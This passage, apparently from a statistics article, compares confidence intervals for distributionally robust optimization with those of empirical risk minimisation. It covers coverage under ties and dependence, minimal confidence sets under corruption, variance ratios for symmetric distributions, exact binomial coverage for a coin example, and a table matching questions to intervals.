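The published version cites a finite-sample inequality that bounds the true risk of every parameter at once. With probability at least $1-e^{-C_1\rho}$, each risk is at most its worst-case value over the ball plus $C_2\rho/n$. The constants depend on the problem, so the inequality can't give a 95% interval of the right width.

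### Ties and dependent data

If several parameters tie for the lowest average risk, the minimum over their noisy estimates is too low on average, so the upper bound covers $r_0$ less often than it should. With two tied parameters whose losses are independent and have equal variance, the one-sided 95% bound covers $r_0$ in $0.95^2\approx90\%$ of large samples, and with five such parameters in 77%. The two-sided interval at $2\beta=3.84$ still covers $r_0$ exactly 95% of the time with two tied parameters, but nearly all its misses are now the dangerous kind, where $u_n$ falls below $r_0$.

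The calibration fails for a different reason when observations are dependent. The margin from the ball reflects the variance of a single loss, but the sampling error of the average depends on the long-run variance, which includes correlations over time. If the loss at $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ has correlation $0.5^k$ at lag $k$, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary one, and the nominal 95% interval covers about 74% of the time. Duchi and colleagues propose splitting the record into consecutive blocks, computing a bound for each, and setting the margin from the spread of those bounds.

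### A bound on risk is not an interval for the parameter

The upper end $u_n$ also bounds the true average risk of the fitted parameter, because that risk exceeds $r_0$ only by order $1/n$, while the margin is of order $1/\sqrt n$. However, the parameter that attains $u_n$ is a biased estimate of $\theta_{\text{avg}}$. In the coin example, the bias can be as large as 1.96 standard errors.

We could try to turn the risk bound into a set of parameters by keeping every $\theta$ whose sample loss is at most $u_n$. With 80 heads in 400 tosses, the sample loss is $0.08+(\theta-0.2)^2/2$ and $u_n=0.0910$, so the set runs from 0.05 to 0.35. This set is almost four times as wide as the ordinary interval for $p$ because the risk is flat near its minimum. Its width shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it requires sixteen times as much data.

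The ball does produce a calibrated parameter interval if the analyst uses compatible parameters, as with Wasserstein balls. For a single coordinate, the interval runs from its smallest to its largest compatible value, again with $2\beta=3.84$ under smoothness conditions. For the coin, this gives the ordinary interval, 0.161 to 0.239. Computing such an interval requires searching over $Q$ for extreme parameters, whereas a DRO solver searches for extreme losses.

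### How short can such intervals be?

An interval with exact coverage is not necessarily the shortest possible. Theories of minimal length usually impose a stronger requirement than 95% coverage: the probability of missing the truth must fall exponentially with the sample size $n$. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study this requirement when an adversary may also corrupt the data by moving a share $\alpha$ of the probability anywhere before sampling. The probability that the confidence set misses the truth must be below about $e^{-rn}$ for every true distribution in the model and every such corruption.

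Their candidate contains each distribution $P$ in the model for which some $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n,Q)\le r\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\alpha.$$

The KL part allows for sampling error and the total variation part for corruption. They prove that, whatever the data, this set is contained in every closed set that has the required guarantee and varies continuously with the observed distribution. The set can fail the guarantee for continuous data, because the KL divergence used here is infinite between the sample and any continuous distribution. Enlarging the set by an arbitrarily small amount restores the guarantee, so it is better seen as the limit of valid sets than as the smallest of them.

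Without a model for the data, even this smallest set is too large to bound many risks. It contains every distribution formed by moving a share $1-e^{-r}$ of the sample's probability to a single point anywhere. With $n=400$ and $e^{-rn}=0.05$, that share is about 0.75%. If the loss is unbounded, the worst-case risk is therefore infinite. The empirical likelihood ball avoids this by containing only reweightings of the sample, but it loses coverage of the true distribution.

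Under an assumed model, the minimal set gives a useful lower limit on interval length. For data from a symmetric distribution with a log-concave density of known shape and unknown centre, such as the normal, Chan and colleagues show that any fixed-width interval around a continuous estimator has a half-width of at least the largest radius of the minimal set. Intervals around a version of Huber's robust estimator, which caps the influence of extreme observations, come arbitrarily close to this limit.

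For clean normal data with standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2r}$, and the sample mean attains it. Setting $r=3.0/n$ makes $e^{-rn}$ about 5% and gives a half-width of $2.45\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, about 25% wider than the calibrated $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. This comparison is only rough, since the theory holds $r$ fixed as $n$ grows.

Corruption requires a much larger half-width. With $\sigma=1$ and $r=0.43$, the limit is 0.93 for clean data, but Chan and colleagues compute 2 when $\alpha=0.1$. Their formula also implies that at $\alpha=0.1$ no finite half-width works once $r$ reaches 0.51. If the chance of a miss only has to tend to zero, the median is optimal, with a half-width of about 0.25 that more data cannot reduce.

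An interval can also be longer than the minimal set. For the least favourable data at $r=0.43$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the minimal set has two pieces, from $-2$ to $-0.83$ and from $0.83$ to $2$, while the Huber interval also covers the gap between them. The two-piece set is hard to compute in general, which is the main argument for the interval.

Chan and colleagues use the KL divergence with the empirical distribution as its first argument, and Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting ball a likelihood ambiguity set. Other balls can give much looser bounds under the exponential guarantee. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) calculates how large they must be to contain the KL ball. A chi-square ball would need an infinite radius, so its bound is the largest possible loss. At radius $\beta/n$ and 95% coverage, however, the choice between chi-square and KL has no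 effect to first order.

Ganguly and Sutter (2023), in *Optimal Confidence Intervals via Moderate Deviations Theory*, work between these two regimes by letting the probability that the interval misses the true value fall like $e^{-rb_n}$, where $b_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. The endpoints of their interval are the smallest and largest values of the target over an ambiguity set. The process that generated the data determines the distance that defines this set, whereas most DRO work picks a divergence for convenience. For large $n$, their interval is the shortest, to leading order, among those with the same point estimator and the same guarantee, and unlike the fixed-$r$ intervals it shrinks to the true value. In a later revision, they relate this result to earlier work on minimal sets and note that the papers on exact coverage had not studied optimality.

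For a sample mean, the half-width is $\sigma\sqrt{2rb_n/n}$. With $r=1$ and $b_n=\log n$, the probability that the interval misses the true mean is at most of order $1/n$. The interval is 1.8 times as long as the 95% interval at 400 observations and 2.3 times as long at 40,000.

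## How do the intervals compare with those of ordinary empirical risk minimisation?

A robust interval and an ERM interval from the same data usually differ in width, but to interpret the difference we need to know whether both intervals are for the same quantity. They are for different quantities in the biased coin example, but for the same quantity when we estimate the centre of a symmetric distribution, where the robust interval can be narrower or wider than the ERM interval.

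### Different targets

For the coin with $p=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, the limiting standard deviation is 0.40 for the ERM estimate and 0.55 for the robust estimate, so the robust interval is 1.375 times as wide. The worst-case coin raises the probability of heads and also magnifies the sampling error in it by this ratio, which is the slope of the robust target as a function of $p$. The ratio grows as heads become rarer, reaching 2.03 at $p=0.05$ and 3.46 at $p=0.01$.

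The robust interval is wider, but it can be narrower relative to the quantity it estimates. With 400 tosses, it extends about 13% of its target on either side, compared with about 20% for the ERM interval. This is because the robust target is twice as large as the ERM target, while its standard error is less than twice as large.

Neither interval can replace the other, because their targets differ. At 400 tosses the targets are about seven robust standard errors apart, and that number grows like $\sqrt n$. Even with a small ball, $c=0.1$ or $\rho=0.005$, the robust target is 0.24, and the robust interval contains the ordinary target of 0.2 in only about 54% of samples of 400 tosses and almost never at 4,000.

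To see how much robustness changes the answer, an analyst can estimate the difference between the two targets. For the coin, the estimated difference is $c\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. With 80 heads in 400 tosses it is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.0075. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.034, more than four times as large, because it ignores that both estimates rise and fall with the same $\hat p$. In a larger model, the analyst can compute both estimates on every bootstrap resample and measure the spread of their difference.

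### The same target

Now suppose $X$ is symmetric around an unknown centre $\mu$, with variance 1, and we estimate $\mu$ with squared loss. For a chi-square ball of any radius, both methods estimate $\mu$ as long as the worst-case risk is finite, so we can compare their limiting variances directly.

Put the centre at zero to simplify the algebra, and write $m_4=\mathbb{E}X^4$ and $m_6=\mathbb{E}X^6$. If $c\le\sqrt{m_4-1}$, no weight reaches zero, and the worst-case weight at the centre is

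$$L(x)=1+a\,(x^2-1),\qquad a=\frac{c}{\sqrt{m_4-1}}.$$

The gradient of the loss is $-X$. By symmetry, the noise in the dual variables drops out of the sandwich formula, so the robust variance is $\mathbb{E}[L^2X^2]$ divided by the squared curvature of the worst-case risk.

To find the curvature, move the prediction from 0 to $d$. The mean loss becomes $(1+d^2)/2$ and the standard deviation of the loss becomes $\tfrac12\sqrt{m_4-1+4d^2}$, so the worst-case risk is

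$$\tfrac12(1+d^2)+\tfrac c2\sqrt{m_4-1+4d^2}.$$

Its second derivative at $d=0$ is $1+2a$. The variance of the sample mean is 1 on the same scale, and expanding $\mathbb{E}[L^2X^2]$ gives

$$\frac{\text{robust variance}}{\text{ERM variance}}=\frac{1+2c\sqrt{m_4-1}+c^2\,\dfrac{m_6-2m_4+1}{m_4-1}}{\Big(1+\dfrac{2c}{\sqrt{m_4-1}}\Big)^2}.$$

The table evaluates this at $c=0.5$ for five distributions, each rescaled to variance 1.

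| Distribution | $m_4$ | $m_6$ | Ratio of variances | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 3.86 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal | 3 | 15 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 4 | 40 | 2.20 | 1.48 |
| Laplace | 6 | 90 | 3.43 | 1.85 |
| Student's t, 7 degrees of freedom | 5 | 125 | 4.56 | 2.13 |

The ratio of the variances is also the ratio of the sample sizes the two methods need for intervals of equal width. The robust method needs about 343 observations with Laplace data, and about 51 with uniform data, to match the width that ERM gets from 100.

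For a small radius the ratio is approximately

$$1+\frac{2c\,(m_4-3)}{\sqrt{m_4-1}},$$

so a small ball narrows the interval if $m_4$ is below 3, the value for the normal distribution, and widens it if $m_4$ is above 3. For normal data the ratio is exactly $1+3c^2/(1+\sqrt2\,c)^2$, which is above one at every positive radius. It could hardly be otherwise, because the sample mean is the most efficient estimator of a normal centre.

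The same ratio applies to the slopes of a correctly specified linear regression whose errors are symmetric and independent of the covariates. In this case, $m_4$ and $m_6$ are the moments of the standardised errors.

With a Wasserstein ball and squared-distance cost, the robust estimate of a mean is the sample mean at every radius if observations may move anywhere on the line, so the ratio is exactly one.

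### Why the extremes matter

In large samples, the error of the sample mean is the average of the deviations $x_i$. The error of the robust estimate is approximately the average of

$$x_i\;\frac{1+a\,(x_i^2-1)}{1+2a}.$$

The multiplier on $x_i$ exceeds one only when $x_i^2>3$, so an observation affects the robust estimate more than it affects the sample mean only if it is more than $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ standard deviations from the centre. This cutoff does not depend on the radius.

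The edges of a uniform distribution are exactly $\sqrt3$ standard deviations from the centre, so no observation gets a multiplier above one, and the robust variance has to be lower. At $c=0.5$ the multiplier is 0.21 for an observation near the centre. Shrinking its influence loses little, because interior points of a uniform sample give little information about where the edges are, and the edges determine the centre.

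The extreme observations in a Laplace sample are mostly noise. The robust estimator gives an observation five standard deviations from the centre a multiplier of 4.4, so it affects the estimate as much as an observation 22 standard deviations out would affect the sample mean. Observations near the centre are more informative, because the Laplace density peaks there. The sample median relies on them and has a limiting variance of 0.5, about a seventh of the robust estimator's.

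A larger ball strengthens both effects. At the largest radius that leaves every weight positive, $a=1$ and the variance ratio reduces to $m_6/9$. The ratio is 0.43 for the uniform distribution, 1.67 for the normal and 10 for the Laplace.

### Is the narrower interval a real gain?

For uniform data the robust interval is 29% narrower and has the same limiting coverage, but it relies on the distribution being symmetric. If the distribution has a small third moment $m_3$, the robust target shifts from the mean by about $a\,m_3/(1+2a)$, which is $0.26\,m_3$ for a nearly uniform distribution with $c=0.5$.

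Suppose $m_3=0.1$ and $n=400$. The shift is then 0.026, about three quarters of the robust standard error, and the robust interval covers the mean in roughly 89% of samples. With 1,600 observations, its coverage falls to about 68%. The ERM interval has 95% coverage at both sample sizes. Checking the data for skewness would not usually catch the problem, because a 5% test of whether the skewness is zero would detect this much asymmetry in only about 29% of samples of 400.

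The symmetric example may seem to conflict with a general result in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021). Lam proves that, for smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters, no robust modification of ERM lowers the excess average risk in large samples if its tuning parameter, such as the radius, tends to zero.

The argument fits in one line. Write $W$ for the normal limit of the ERM error times $\sqrt n$, and $k$ for the limit of the shift times $\sqrt n$. Then $n$ times the excess risk tends to

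$$\tfrac12(W+k)^\top H(W+k)=\tfrac12W^\top HW+\tfrac12k^\top Hk+k^\top HW.$$

The first term on the right is the excess risk of ERM. The second is never negative, and the third has mean zero conditional on the first, since $W$ and $-W$ are equally likely and give the same first term. A shrinking ball therefore adds a penalty and some noise to the excess risk, so any analyst who dislikes larger and more variable losses should prefer ERM. If the shift is so large that $k$ is infinite, the shrinking ball does even worse relative to ERM.

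Lam applies the theorem to f-divergence balls, type-1 Wasserstein balls and ordinary regularisation. In each case the noise term is the same as for ERM, and only the shift differs. For f-divergences, the printed formula for the shift is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$, judging by the paper's expansion of the worst-case risk. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it would matter to anyone using the formula to correct an estimate.

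The theorem does not cover the uniform example because the radius there stays fixed. The weights therefore do not approach one as the sample grows, and the noise term changes. Without any condition on the distribution, no well-behaved estimator of the mean has a smaller limiting variance than the sample mean.

### What each method needs from the tails

Giving extreme observations heavier weights requires a stronger moment condition. The table lists the order of the highest moment of the data that must be finite when estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution with squared loss.

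| Requirement | ERM | Chi-square ball, fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| The target exists | 2 | 4 |
| The estimate has a normal limit at the root-n rate | 2 | slightly above 6 (8 in Theorem 11) |
| The estimated variance has a root-n error | 4 | 12 |

For t distributions with four or five degrees of freedom, only the ERM interval is calibrated.

The last row matters even for distributions whose moments are all finite. For Laplace data at $c=0.5$, the sixth moment contributes 4.5 of the 7.2 in the numerator of the variance ratio. The most extreme 1% of values account for 82% of that sixth moment, but only 16% of the variance. About 37% of samples of size 100 contain none of these values, and in those samples the plug-in standard error for the robust estimate will usually be much too small. The ERM standard error is affected far less. I therefore expect the robust interval to undercover at such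 sample sizes, though the limit theory cannot determine by how much.

 

### Coverage in finite samples

No published simulation seems to report how often a fixed-radius interval over an f-divergence ball contains $\theta^*$. Duchi and Namkoong prove the limit theorem, but their experiments compare the losses of robust and ordinary fits. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described below do not measure this coverage either.

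We can calculate coverage exactly for the coin, because the number of heads has a binomial distribution. We check whether the interval contains its target for each possible number of heads, then add up the probabilities of those for which it does. The table gives the results for $p=0.2$ and $c=0.5$, with the full sandwich variance. We count samples in which the robust estimate is exactly one half as misses, because the sandwich formula fails there.

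| Tosses | ERM interval contains 0.2 | Robust interval contains 0.4 | Robust estimate is exactly one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| 100 | 93% | 94% | 3% |
| 200 | 94% | 95% | below 1% |
| 400 | 95% | 95% | almost never |

With 100 or more tosses, the robust interval does as well as the ERM interval. At 400 tosses, both contain their targets exactly when the number of heads is between 66 and 96, so they miss in the same samples. At 50 tosses, the robust interval's coverage is too low, and most of its misses come from the corner at one half, even though the target is 0.1 away from it. Projecting the ERM interval for $p$ through the formula for the robust target avoids this problem and restores the coverage to 94%.

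The coin has only two possible losses, so these figures can't be generalised to heavy-tailed data or to models with many parameters. The closest published evidence for fitted parameters comes from Guo and colleagues. Their ambiguity set also stays the same size as the sample grows, but it consists of mixtures of known sources. In their study, normal and bootstrap intervals kept 95% coverage only in the regular designs.

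Other studies hold the radius fixed but give intervals for a worst-case value. *Sensitivity analysis under the $f$-sensitivity models* (2022) considers treatment effects when an unmeasured variable may have influenced who received the treatment. Limiting that influence to an f-divergence of at most $\rho$ gives lower and upper bounds on an average outcome. In 500 simulated datasets at each of several values of $\rho$, the intervals for these bounds had coverage close to 95% in almost all settings, with a simulation error of about one percentage point. This result is encouraging for intervals for the worst-case risk, but bounding a mean involves no minimisation over $\theta$, so the simulations don't test intervals that require an estimated Hessian.

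*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) tests a margin of error for a robust reward, the lowest expected reward over nearby distributions. The margin comes from an inequality that holds at every sample size. In simulations with a single context and a single action, it was at least 2.79 times the 95% quantile of the actual error for every distribution and sample size. Intervals based on the inequality are therefore valid, but they were much wider than necessary in these simulations. The actual error shrank at almost exactly the root-n rate, with a fitted exponent of $-0.498$.

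"Coverage" can also refer to a guarantee on losses. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) picks the radius so that the robust objective is at least as high as the realised loss in 90% or more of the validation batches. A large enough radius always meets this condition. In the paper's purchasing problem, a radius of 1 leads to the most cautious order and 100% coverage. This coverage does not measure whether an interval around the decision contains the best decision.

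For balls that shrink as the sample grows, the published coverage results concern the lowest average risk. *Higher-Order Expansion and Bartlett Correctability of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) simulates a regression through the origin with 30 and 50 observations. The uncorrected intervals covered the lowest risk less often than their nominal level. A Bartlett correction, which widens the interval to offset the leading error in its coverage, brought coverage closer to nominal. With 30 observations and a nominal level of 80%, two versions of the correction reached 75.4% and 78.7%. Blanchet and colleagues did study fitted parameters in a simulation of Wasserstein regression and found coverage near 95%, but their target was the parameters that minimise average risk.

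### Choosing an interval

The analyst should decide which question to answer before choosing an interval, because the question determines the target, and the target limits which intervals are suitable. In the table, the interval for the lowest average risk is the one Duchi and colleagues calibrate. The interval for the lowest worst-case risk relies on a limit theorem like those Dentcheva and colleagues prove for optimal values.

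| Question asked | Estimator | Interval | Target covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parameter is best if future data resemble the sample? | ERM | Estimate ± 1.96 sandwich standard errors | $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ |
| Which parameter is best against any shift of size $\rho$? | f-divergence DRO, fixed radius | Full sandwich, including noise in $\lambda$ and $\eta$ | $\theta^*$ at that $\rho$ |
| The same, when the estimate is near a corner | f-divergence DRO, fixed radius | Projection of a confidence set for the unknown distribution | $\theta^*$, often with excess coverage |
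| Which parameter is best against any mixture of known groups? | Group DRO | Union of intervals over plausible group weights | The group-robust target |
| How much does robustness change the answer? | ERM and fixed-radius DRO | Bootstrap of the difference, refitting both | $\theta^*-\theta_{\text{avg}}$ |
| What is $\theta_{\text{avg}}$, given a fit with radius $\beta/n$? | f-divergence DRO, shrinking radius | Subtract the shift, then use the ERM standard error | $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ |
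| Which parameters are compatible with a small Wasserstein ball? | Wasserstein DRO, budget $\eta/n$ | Compatible region | $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ |
| How low can the average risk be? | f-divergence DRO, radius $1.92/n$ when $f''(1)=1$ | $l_n$ to $u_n$ | Lowest average risk |
| How low can the worst-case risk be? | f-divergence DRO, fixed radius | Robust value ± 1.96 standard errors of the dual average | Lowest worst-case risk at that $\rho$ |

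When both estimators target the same parameter, ERM is the sensible default. It needs fewer finite moments, its interval is narrower for normal and heavier-tailed data, and that interval stays calibrated for the mean if the symmetry is only approximate. The fixed-radius chi-square estimator has the narrower interval when the tails are clearly lighter than normal, as with measurements that a device rounds or cuts off at known limits. Even then, an analyst who knows the shape of the distribution would do better with maximum likelihood, which for uniform data has an error of order $1/n$.
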